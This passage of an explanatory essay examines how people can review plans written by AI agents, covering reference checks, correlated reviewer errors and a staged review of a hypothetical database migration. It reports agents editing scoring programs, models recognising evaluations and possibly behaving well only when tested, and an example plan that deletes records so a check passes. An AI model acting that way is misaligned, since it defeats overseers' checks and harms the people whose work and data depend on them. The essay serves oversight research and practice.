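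**Would the plan change if nobody scored it?** The manager imagines that nobody counts open complaints and asks which steps she would still want. She would want someone to list and answer the complaints, but she would drop step 3. The shop's plan fails only this one of the three tests when she applies them to the goal as stated. None of the tests catches the council's postponed motion, which involves no extra step, no extra access and no score.

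A good plan may also depend on a score. An agent that prepares a student for an exam, for example, should plan around the marking scheme. A manager can only guess what an agent would do without a score unless she can run it both with and without one. Developers can separate the score from the aim more directly. In the research tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read one scoring program and sometimes edit it, while a separate evaluator recomputes the result from data the agent can't reach. Such checks are still uncommon. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current methods as underdeveloped because they often rely on language models that read the agent's reasoning afterwards.

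An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently there. Some models in Gui's study noted that they were in a benchmark and kept looking for the answer, which at least made the behaviour visible. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be harder to catch. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

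The loan experiment suggests that, instead of removing a score, a reviewer can change one detail that shouldn't affect the plan and ask the agent to plan again. A traveller could repeat a hotel request through an account on which the firm earns no commission and see whether the agent picks the same hotel. The reviewer has to repeat each request several times, because agents can give different answers to the same question, and has to guess which detail matters. If the researchers had changed the applicants' ages instead of their nationalities, they would probably have found nothing.

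## What an untrusted plan can be checked against

A reference is whatever a reviewer compares a plan with to say that it is wrong. A nurse finds out that half an hour is too short for the vaccine fridge by comparing the plan with a thermometer reading, and a manager sees that closing unanswered complaints is the wrong goal by comparing the plan with what she wanted. In a procedural HAZOP, the reference is mostly the written step itself, so a reviewer who suspects the steps needs a different reference.

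### The oracle problem

Software testers often face this difficulty. A tester can easily run a program that works out the shortest route for a van with 200 deliveries, but she can't tell from the route alone whether a shorter one exists. Testers call whatever lets them tell right output from wrong an "oracle", and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines two qualities an oracle can have. Let *G*(*a*) mean that a program's behaviour *a* really is acceptable, and *D*(*a*) that the oracle accepts it.

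- A sound oracle accepts nothing wrong: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*).
- A complete oracle accepts everything right: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*).

In general, an oracle can't be both sound and complete. Rejecting every plan is sound and approving every plan is complete, but neither method is useful. *G* is also only theoretical, because nobody knows the whole truth except in trivial cases.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four kinds, and a plan's reviewer has an equivalent of each. Specified oracles come from a formal statement of what the program should do, and the equivalent for a plan is a written request. Derived oracles come from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, and the equivalent is a plan that worked before. Implicit oracles detect behavior that is wrong in any program, such as a crash, and some outcomes are likewise unacceptable whatever the plan is for. When there is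 no automatic oracle, a person has to judge. Only 56 of the 694 publications in the survey cover this last case, which is the usual one for somebody approving an agent's plan.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as rules of thumb that are useful but sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision. The same is true of every reference a plan can be checked against, and each misses different kinds of flaws.

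### Six references for one plan

Suppose a head teacher asks an agent to "organise a Year 5 trip to the science museum on 12 June for under £600". Year 5 has 60 children. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Book a 49-seat coach for 12 June.
2. Offer places to the first 45 children whose parents reply.
3. Buy museum tickets for 45 children and 4 adults.
4. Send the parents the times.

The plan has all three kinds of flaw. The museum is closed on 12 June for a private event, but the agent relied on the ordinary opening hours on the museum's website. The plan has no step for collecting the children's inhalers and other medicines. The head wanted every child to go, but the plan leaves 15 behind to keep costs down.

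| Reference | The museum is closed (false premise) | No step collects medicines (incomplete) | 15 children stay behind (wrong goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | Missed | Missed, unless the request mentions medicines | Missed, because the plan fits the words |
| List of forbidden states | Missed, if the reviewer also thinks the museum is open | Found, if the list covers medicines | Found, if the list covers it |
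| Second plan made independently | Found, if its author checked the date elsewhere | Found, if its author remembered | Found, if its author understood the head better |
| Simulation or dry run | Found, if the trial involves the real date | Found only if a child needs a medicine during the trial | Missed, because the trial goes smoothly |
| Similar plan that worked before | Missed, because the closure is new | Found, if the old plan had the step | Found, if the old trip took everyone |
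| Reviewer's own knowledge | Found only if the reviewer has heard about the event | Found, if the reviewer has run trips | Found, if the reviewer is the head |

The written request is the easiest reference to use. It is worth using because Sun and colleagues found that broken limits were by far the most common error in the best models' plans. With the request in front of her, the head would notice a coach booked for 13 June or a bill for £700. But the request leaves out everything she took for granted.

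A list of forbidden states can include "a child travels without their medicine" and "a child misses the trip because of money". The list applies whichever kind of flaw leads to the harm, so reviewers can also work backwards from it to find missing steps. However, the reviewer has to predict whether the plan will reach a forbidden state. Even if "children arrive at a closed museum" is on the list, a reviewer who believes the website's incorrect opening times will approve the plan.

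The head could ask her deputy to plan the trip without seeing the agent's version, then compare the two plans. A difference shows her where to look but not which plan is right, and it may be harmless. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper about using AI in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) points out that five experienced engineers will construct five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) for the same system. Even where the plans agree, both may be wrong, for instance if the deputy reads the same web page as the agent.

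A dry run shows only the conditions on the day it takes place. If a teacher travelled to the museum a week early, she would learn how long the journey takes and where a coach can park, but she would find the museum open. The agent would do better to try buying tickets for 12 June and stop just before paying, because it would find none on sale. Even a realistic trial needs somebody to judge the result. A coach carrying 45 children looks like success to anyone who doesn't know about the other 15, so a dry run always depends on a second reference.

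Last year's plan may contain details that nobody thinks to put in a request, such as the name of the person who carries the medicines. But it worked under last year's conditions, which may have changed. A dangerous plan can also succeed many times, as cleaning pipes with natural gas did before the Kleen Energy explosion.

Of the references in the table, only the reviewer's own knowledge includes what the head wanted but didn't write down. If she hands the approval to a colleague, the colleague has only her wording to go by.

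### Changing the request

A reviewer who doesn't know the right plan may still know how it should change when the request changes, and can check for that change. Testers call this metamorphic testing. Unlike the earlier test for hidden goals, it changes a detail that should affect the plan.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) applies the idea to word problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most. A language model turns the problem into equations, and ordinary software solves them. The check assigns each number in the text a role, such as a capacity or a cost, and tests whether changing the number affects the result as that role requires. For example, giving the factory more machine hours can't lower its best possible profit. A full check solves 25 small problems, each in milliseconds, and doesn't require the correct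 answer.

The paper proves that the alarms are genuine and identifies the errors that no check of this type can detect. But the proof takes the roles as given, and a language model extracts them from the text, so a misread role could still make the check's result wrong.

The head could ask the agent to plan again for a Year 5 with 90 children. If the agent still offers 45 places, the number of children doesn't affect how many can go, and she should ask what does. This check won't reveal the missing medicines, because the request contains nothing about them that she could change.

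### Evidence supplied by the suspect

Suppose the agent adds the line "Museum open on 12 June (checked)" to its plan. If the head checks the plan against that line, she is only comparing one statement of the agent's belief with another.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogued failures in systems that check the reasoning of language models, and traced all of them to what the checker had to work from, none to its judgement. One checker passed all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the model under test had divided the problem into the wrong parts and passed those parts to the checker. In another failure, the checker had to verify a condition that the model under test had itself declared.

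Formal methods have the same weakness. *Grading the Graders* reports that even the most rigorous scheme it surveyed checks proofs of statements that a language model wrote, so a model can correctly prove the wrong statement. A checker that tests preconditions and effects also depends on whoever writes its table. The head therefore needs evidence that didn't pass through the agent, and in this case a phone call to the museum would be enough.

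### What two reviewers miss together

Two reviewers should find more flaws than one, because each can catch what the other misses. The benefit depends on how often they miss the same flaws. If each misses a share *p* of the flaws, the share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same flaws. The formula is just the definition of correlation, ρ = (*P* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), rearranged. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws:

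- If ρ = 0, both miss 0.1² = 1%.
- If ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.
- If ρ = 1, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 55% of the flaws that got past the first, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. She is still worth having, because she catches nearly half of those flaws. But multiplying the two miss rates together underestimates the share of flaws that get past both reviewers by a factor of more than five.

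Even if reviewers never talk to each other, their misses can be correlated because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a set of plans has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are hard. Each reviewer misses 70 of the hard flaws and 30 of the 900 easy ones, or 10% overall. The table compares this with the case where all the flaws are equally hard to find.

| Number of separate reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss, if every flaw is equally hard | Flaws that all of them miss, if 100 are hard |
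|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 24 |

The first reviewer catches most of the easy flaws, so 70% of those left for the second are hard. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this effect in chains of AI checkers and derives an upper limit on their reliability when they share blind spots. Adding reviewers doesn't help catch a flaw that none of them can see.

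### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote on the answer. The argument depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

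Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

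Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Copying is unlikely to explain this, because every shared fault the researchers had analysed appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Testing may also remove the faults found in only one program and leave the shared ones, as in the example with 100 hard flaws.

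The experiment covered a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced programmer's version also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. The same caution applies to a second plan for the school trip, because the deputy and the agent start from the same request and can both easily overlook anything it omits.

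### Whether a second language model is independent

Asking a second language model to check a plan costs almost nothing, so an office is more likely to do that than to ask a deputy head. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

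Models from the same company agreed more often, but using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers allowed for company and other shared features. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made.

The 60% measures how often two wrong models agree, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. Agreement is more dangerous for someone comparing two plans, though, because they would question wrong plans that differ but see identical ones as confirmation.

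*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If models' misses in reviewing plans were as closely correlated, two models that each miss 10% of flaws would both miss the same 7.9%. Forecasting is a different task from reviewing, so this is only an illustration.

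How an office combines the models' opinions matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. An office checking a plan should therefore investigate an objection even if only one model raises it. If one model in 15 objects that the museum may be closed, somebody should phone the museum. This will produce more false alarms than a majority vote would.

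A second review by the same model can also be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that, of the defects reported by either of two reviews by the same model, 52.2% were reported by both. The second review therefore adds many new findings, though some may be wrong.

### Models checking their own plans

The least independent reviewer is the model that wrote the plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model wrote and verified its own plans for block-stacking puzzles. The results improved modestly, but the model approved many plans that didn't work. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises later work by Stechly and colleagues, who found that a model's criticism of its own plans could make them worse, and that the gains came from a sound external checker.

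Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 study of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. This suggests starting a new conversation and presenting the plan as another person's work, which takes little effort. It can't help with the museum, because a model that relies on the website will rely on it in the new conversation too.

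Some evidence also supports self-checking and model reviewers generally. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* argues that planning suits self-criticism better than general reasoning does, because the problem supplies rules and the model can work through its plan against them as a plan checker does. This is plausible for puzzles, where the text contains every rule, but a school has rules that nobody has written down.

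*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) claims that a separate judge model, using only plain-language criticism, found most of the errors in plans for agents that carry out physical tasks. Dantas and colleagues rate this study as having a high risk of bias. Studies with that rating typically have limited testing in one field, claims not backed by numbers, and results graded by a language model without correct answers to compare them with.

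### People who approve plans

If models miss the same flaws as the plan's author, people might be the better check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people, recruited online, who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and acted in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit its plans by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the others had to accept them. Separately, half could correct the agent while it worked. All participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

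The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with sound ones. The table covers people who couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same text. The ranges are for the groups with and without control over execution, and the last column is for people who controlled neither planning nor execution.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct outcomes without human involvement |
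|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros, then sell dollars | One step contains both trades, but the agent takes only one action per step | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step finds the full card number | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step is unnecessary, and the agent booked twice | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 3–6% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 13–16% | 98% |
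| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

Averaged over the groups, about 13% of participants distrusted a flawed plan, and about the same share distrusted a sound one. Their approval was therefore almost no help in telling whether a plan had a flaw. He and colleagues think this was because the plans were plausible, since each had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of the request. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

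The card plan was flawed by the researchers' standard, but it led to a correct outcome 78% of the time, so people who expected it to work were usually right. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, since at least 80% of people trusted it and it never worked as written.

Editing helped little. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to 10–13%. On the card task, which needed an extra step, the average quality of the plans didn't improve. People used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, which fits the general difficulty of noticing what is missing. They also damaged sound plans, and success on the alarm task fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

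GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models of 2026, so its rate of flaws is no guide to current agents. The flaws were also simple, and none involved a false belief about the world or a wrong goal. The result about human reviewers may apply better, because a stronger model's plans will look at least as plausible, and a reviewer who has approved 50 good plans in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

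Reading the plan first may make it harder to notice what is missing. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's analysis spends most of the time, perhaps 60% to 70% by the paper's estimate, checking what it contains and little time looking for what it lacks. The engineer also tends to drop concerns that the AI didn't raise. Siddique proposes that people do their own analysis before they see the AI's. The argument is theoretical, but Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. For the school trip, the head could spend two minutes listing what a trip needs before she opens the plan.

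### What plant operators have that these users lacked

The study's participants had the request, a list of the agent's possible actions and a short tutorial. The card and the broken television weren't theirs, and they had never watched this agent work. An operator in a procedural HAZOP has usually done the job many times, and that kind of experience helped the refinery team find the misplaced pump step.

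Siddique treats such operational experience as a competence separate from technical knowledge, because people gain it by watching how systems fail in practice. Familiarity with AI doesn't replace it. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, people with more experience with language models or automatic assistants were no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

Some people who approve agents' plans do resemble operators. A school secretary who has arranged ten trips would ask about the medicines at once, even if she knew little about AI. Her experience is less useful if the agent chooses a method she has never used, such as a new booking service with its own cancellation rules.

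Experienced reviewers can also make the same mistakes. Operators at the Texas City refinery routinely overfilled the column, so two of them would probably both have accepted a procedure that called for overfilling it. Someone from another plant would know less about that column, but would be more likely to ask why it was filled so high.

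## A review that examines the plan before the deviations

A reviewer can have good references, such as a server log or a colleague who knows the work, and still miss a flaw because no question led them to it. A constructed example shows how the choice and order of questions affect what reviewers find.

A chain of six opticians' shops keeps 20,000 customer records, including eye tests, in a database on an old rented server. The operations manager asks an AI agent to "move the customer database to the new server this weekend and retire the old one". The agent proposes to start on Saturday morning:

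1. Close the booking website, so that the data stops changing.
2. Export the database to a file on the old server.
3. Load the file into the new server.
4. Delete from the old database any records that the new server rejected, so that the totals match.
5. Verify that both servers hold the same number of records.
6. Connect the website to the new server.
7. Reopen the website.
8. Wipe the old server.

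The plan has a false premise, an omission and a step that pursues a substitute for the manager's goal. The agent believes that only the website changes the database, but the shop tills change it too. No step sets up nightly backups of the new server, and the current backup program runs on the old one. Step 4 makes two numbers equal, but the manager wants every record moved. The new server requires a date of birth, which 300 of the records lack.

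If the agent carries out all eight steps perfectly, those 300 customers disappear from the system. Any eye test a shop saves after the export also disappears when the agent wipes the old server. From then on, the company has no new backups.

### The ordinary review

The manager and the shops' technician first use the short form of procedural HAZOP, in which they ask, for each step, what happens if the agent doesn't perform it or performs it wrong. They leave out step 5, following the rule that "verify" steps need no review. The other seven steps give 14 questions. These are five of the rows.

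| Step | Question | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the website | Not performed | The command fails | Bookings made after the export never reach the new server | None | Have the agent load the site and confirm that it is closed |
| 2. Export the database | Performed wrong | The disk fills up and the file ends early | The new server receives only some of the records | Step 5 compares the totals | None |
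| 4. Delete rejected records | Not performed | The agent overlooks the list of rejected records | The totals differ and the agent stops | Step 5 | None |
| 4. Delete rejected records | Performed wrong | The agent deletes records that the new server accepted | The totals differ and the agent stops | Step 5 | Limit the deletion to records on the list |
| 8. Wipe the old server | Performed wrong | The agent wipes it before the loading has finished | The company loses the database | Last night's backup | Lock step 8 until step 5 has passed |

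Most of this is useful. The agent should confirm that the website has closed, and software should lock the wipe until the check has passed. But the review misses all three planted flaws, and two of its rows reinforce them. In the first row, the team worries that the website may stay open, which strengthens the impression that closing it is enough. In the last row, the team relies on the nightly backup without asking what will make the next one.

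A sharp colleague might still object to deleting customers' records, and the method allows such an objection, but the finding would then come from her and not from the 14 questions.

### The same plan in five stages

The changed review puts those two questions last. Reviewers first examine the goal and scope, the assumptions about the current state, what is missing, and what each step causes when the agent does it exactly as written. This sequence is an illustration assembled from existing methods, not a tested standard. The example's flaws were chosen to fit the stages, so the example can't show that the sequence works.

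| Stage | Reference | Main finding | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and scope | What the manager wrote down before she read the plan | Step 4 sacrifices customers to make the totals match | 10 |
| Assumptions about the present state | The old server's connection log and a trial load | The shops' tills also change the database | 8 |
| What is absent | A list of harms, and the technician's knowledge of the machines | Nothing backs up the new server | 9 |
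| Each step exactly as written | A calculation from the steps themselves | Step 5 can't detect rejected records | 8 |
| Deviations | The revised plan | A till that is switched off over the weekend will look for the old server on Monday | 20 |

**Goal and scope.** Before she opens the plan, the manager writes down what must be true when the job is over and what the agent may change. Every customer's record and eye tests must be on the new server, and the shops and the website must work on Monday morning. The agent may change the two servers and the website's settings. She then checks whether the goal requires each of the eight steps. It doesn't require step 4, because deleting a customer from the old database does nothing to get that customer into the new one. Step 8 wipes the old server, which isn't necessary this weekend, because by "retire" she meant that the company should stop using it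 and paying for it.

In practice she would send the plan back at this point, but suppose that she notes both problems and carries on.

**Assumptions about the present state.** For each step, she and the technician ask what has to be true now for the step to work, and how the agent came to believe it. Step 1 works only if no program besides the website changes the database. The agent had read the website's settings, which name the database, but had never looked for other programs. The technician opens the old server's connection log and finds connections from 12 tills. The log is a good reference because the server records every connection automatically, including those the agent doesn't know about.

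Step 3 works only if the new server accepts the old records. The technician tests this by loading a copy of the data, and the server rejects 300 records. Nobody has deleted anything yet, so the only loss is the half hour spent on the trial.

To find what the plan lacks, the reviewers now set the steps aside and list three harms: the company loses customers' records, strangers read them, or the shops can't use them. They then ask what prevents each harm while the website is closed, once the new server is in use, and after the old server is gone, which makes nine questions.

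In the ordinary review, the team wrote "the nightly backup" as the obvious way to recover lost records once the old server is gone. The answer changes when the reviewers have to name the machine that makes the backup, because the agent has just wiped that machine. If neither reviewer knew where the backup program ran, they would probably have written down the wrong answer and moved on. Using the same nine questions, the reviewers also find that the shops cannot go back to the old server if the new one fails on Monday.

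In this stage, the reviewers assume that the agent carries out each step exactly as written, and they follow the data through the plan. If the old database holds *n* records and the new server rejects *r* of them, the new server holds *n* − *r* after step 3. Step 4 deletes the same *r* records from the old database, leaving *n* − *r* there too. The totals in step 5 therefore match for any value of *r*, and the check would pass even if the new server had rejected 19,999 of the 20,000 records. The check can still catch a file that ends early, as the ordinary review assumed. This stage requires no outside knowledge, only working through the steps with real numbers.

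**Deviations.** The agent then writes a new plan that takes account of the findings:

1. After the shops close on Saturday, stop the website and the tills from changing the old database.
2. Export the database to a file on the old server.
3. Load the file into the new server, with the rule about dates of birth switched off.
4. Compare every record on the new server with the original, and stop if any is missing or different.
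5. Start nightly backups of the new server.
6. Restore the first backup on a spare machine to see whether it works.
7. Connect the website and the tills to the new server.
8. Reopen the website.
9. Disconnect the old server without changing its data.
10. After 30 days, ask the manager whether to wipe it.

The two questions about deviations now apply to all ten steps, including the checks. Under "not performed", the technician points out that two shops switch their tills off for the weekend, so the agent may connect only some of the tills in step 7. On Monday the others would try to connect to a server that is no longer there. He recommends checking that all 12 tills appear in the new server's log before the first shop opens. The ordinary review of the first plan couldn't have produced this row, because that plan didn't mention the tills. The main reason for leaving deviations until last is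 that reviewers who start with them spend their effort on steps that the other stages will remove or rewrite.

The five stages took 55 questions. The reviewers should also ask the goal, assumption and as-written questions about each of the eight new or changed steps. This adds 24 questions and brings the total to 79, compared with 14 for the ordinary review.

### When to send a plan back

Some plans aren't worth taking through all five stages. Bridges and Clark's threshold of 80% accuracy doesn't help identify them, because an eight-step plan with one disastrous step is still 87.5% accurate. It makes more sense to stop the review as soon as a step works against the goal or the reviewer can't tell what a step would change. "Migrate the data" is too vague to review, because the reviewer would have to fill in the steps herself and would then be reviewing her own plan.

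An agent can produce a new plan in a minute or two, whereas rewriting a refinery's procedures may take months. However, a reviewer who returns a plan with the comment "remove step 4" may get a new plan with the same result, such as one that tells the new server to skip incomplete records. The comment "every customer's record has to arrive" makes this less likely.

### Reviewing the checks

The argument for leaving out "check" and "verify" steps applies to checks that somebody skips, but not to checks that can't fail. Step 5 in the agent's first plan was a check that couldn't fail, and the ordinary review cited it as a safeguard in three of the five rows above.

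For each check, a reviewer can ask what result it would give if what it is meant to protect had gone wrong. A comparison of totals detects a file that ends early but misses an eye test that a till has changed, because the number of customers stays the same. The reviewer should also ask whether an earlier step can change what the check measures, as step 4 did.

### Who may approve

Neither reviewer could have found all three planted flaws alone. The manager knew what she wanted but had never heard of the backup program. The technician knew about the tills and the backups but might have thought it reasonable to drop 300 incomplete records. The approval should therefore state that she approves the goal and the limits, and he approves the statements about the machines. Neither the agent nor another copy of its model can stand in for them. Similarly, the review team at Phillips's rebuilt plant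 changed in size but always included at least two operators, according to Bridges and Clark.

Many automated workflows seem to have no step that requires a person's approval. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that checks the structure of an agent's workflow before it runs. In a tiny sample of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval and 27% had structural defects. The check takes less than a second even for large workflows, so an office could run it before asking anyone to read a plan. It works only on workflows fixed in advance, not on plans that an agent makes up as it goes.

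Sometimes a manager has good reason to go ahead despite an open objection. She should have to write the reason down, so that anyone investigating a failure can tell whether she overlooked the problem or accepted it.

### When a revised plan has to come back

The manager approved ten particular steps. If the agent changes them at eleven on Saturday night, her approval may no longer apply, but reviewing every small change would take her all night. She needs to review a change only if it could alter the answer at any of the earlier stages.

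| What happens during the move | Does the plan come back? | Where the review restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The connection drops during the export, and the agent runs the same export again | No, because the step and its effects are the same | |
| The new server runs short of space, and the agent proposes to leave out eye tests more than five years old | Yes | Goal and scope |
| A thirteenth till appears in the log | Yes | Assumptions |
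| The restored backup turns out to be unreadable, and the agent proposes to go on without one | Yes | What is absent |
| The agent proposes to compare the records with a faster program, which locks the old database | Yes | Each step exactly as written |

The agent shouldn't decide which changes count as deviations, because an agent that is stuck has a reason to call its new idea a detail. Ordinary software can compare each command with the approved list and hold anything new until a person has seen it. It can also detect edits to the plan by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if any word does.

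A plan also needs a point where the agent can safely stop and wait. Up to step 6, the agent can reopen the website and the tills on the old server and lose only time. Once the shops have saved new eye tests on the new server, going back means losing them or copying them across by hand. So the agent should settle any doubts before step 7, and the manager has to be reachable on Saturday night.

Agents currently get little help with revising a plan safely. Of the systems Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only one could replace a forbidden action with a permitted one, and only for single actions. None could write a new sequence of actions that followed the rules, and most blocked the action or gave up.

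### Tools that force the question

Parts of this review already exist as software. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool around STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA starts from the observation that many accidents happen while every component works as its designers intended. The analyst lists who or what controls the system and which actions each controller can take, and then considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

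- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action, and this is unsafe.
- The controller takes the action at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

The as-written stage examines whether taking the action could itself be unsafe, and the short form of HAZOP has no equivalent. A team using STPA on the opticians' plan would have had to ask when wiping the old server would be dangerous even if the agent did it correctly and on time.

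Ordinary software decides which entries the analysis must contain, and a language model fills them in. The software creates one slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and for each slot the model must either describe a danger or explain why none applies. With the agent as the only controller, the eight steps would give 32 slots. But the software creates slots only for actions on the list, so the backups that nobody planned wouldn't get one. A filled slot also doesn't always mean the model completed the analysis. When one model's answers broke off in eight slots, the software recorded them as "not applicable", which a hurried reader could take for a judgement that there was no danger.

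The evaluation mostly measured the tool's written output. Models from five companies analysed a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system, and described between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues then used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards or missing types of unsafe action. Without special instructions, the answers averaged 1.03 out of 2. With 21 principles written for this kind of work, they averaged 1.85, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference (1.05). The result is useful for anyone writing instructions for a model reviewer, although the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules.

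The tool also analysed its own design, and the researchers counted how many of eight safeguards for such tools, such as keeping a log of every call to the model, appeared in the analysis. Two strong models together found all eight, and two weaker ones found three. An early run had suggested that stronger instructions led to more safeguards, but the researchers reported that the effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings. The weaker pair found six of the eight with no instructions. A longer description of the same tool also produced more matches, which suggests that the count partly measures how much the model writes. No safety engineer has scored the analyses independently, and nobody has tested whether the tool finds flaws in an agent's plan.

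Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, address a different part of the problem, the dangers in an instruction to a household robot. Their program starts from the instruction rather than a list of steps. Given "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it picks out the child and the delivery and finds in a set of expert-written rules that children move suddenly and a delivery has to stay level. A language model then works out how these properties could combine to cause harm. In this case, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop as designed, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The program then writes a safety requirement to brake more gently when carrying something hot.

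A review of deviations would have listed the emergency stop as a safeguard. The program found the danger because it checked the plan against the experts' rules, which didn't come from the plan. Relying on those rules also limits the program, because it can't find scenarios that depend on a property the experts left out.

The researchers turned 48 instructions into 365 dangerous scenarios and compared the method with a plain request to the same model and with a request to reason step by step about the physics. A second language model and three people with technical backgrounds in safety scored a sample of 108 scenarios from the three methods. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for finding rare or hidden dangers.

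| Method | Human reviewers | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5.29 | 6.66 |
| ARGOS | 7.26 | 8.56 |

The human reviewers and the model judge both ranked ARGOS first, but the model judge generally gave higher scores. It also rated step-by-step reasoning above the plain request, while the reviewers preferred the plain request. The reviewers called some of the step-by-step output "Correct Nonsense". In one scenario about delivering hot water, it listed the danger of slipping six times in different words. Only the model judge scored the final safety requirements, and there ARGOS did slightly better than the plain request, with 7.97 against 7.38.

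Neither tool reads a finished plan. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing so. It describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US that compares people's work plans with 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024 and reports hazards and controls that the plans lack. Past accidents are a good reference for the absence stage because they reveal hazards that a plan's author didn't think of. GPT-4 rated 20 of the system's reports and gave them full marks for accuracy but only 3 out of 5 for completeness, because they missed some risks specific to a facility. A backup program that runs on one particular old server and is missing from the plan is that kind of risk. The model judge in the ARGOS study scored generously, so even 3 out of 5 may be too high.

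### Cost, fatigue and the case for limits

The five-stage review takes a long time. The Phillips team took roughly 1.2 minutes per question. At that rate, the 14 questions of the ordinary review take about 17 minutes and the 79 of the changed one about 95 minutes. The manager gave the job to an agent to save time, and she won't spend that long on every plan.

She could also doubt that more analysis would find more problems. After the HAZOP at Phillips, a legal settlement required a detailed study of human error in the maintenance task that had led to the disaster. Bridges and Clark report that the study confirmed the HAZOP's findings and produced no new recommendations. However, both studies examined how people might depart from the same procedure, so their agreement is unsurprising. The settlement didn't require anyone to examine the procedure's goal, assumptions and omissions, which might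 have revealed more.

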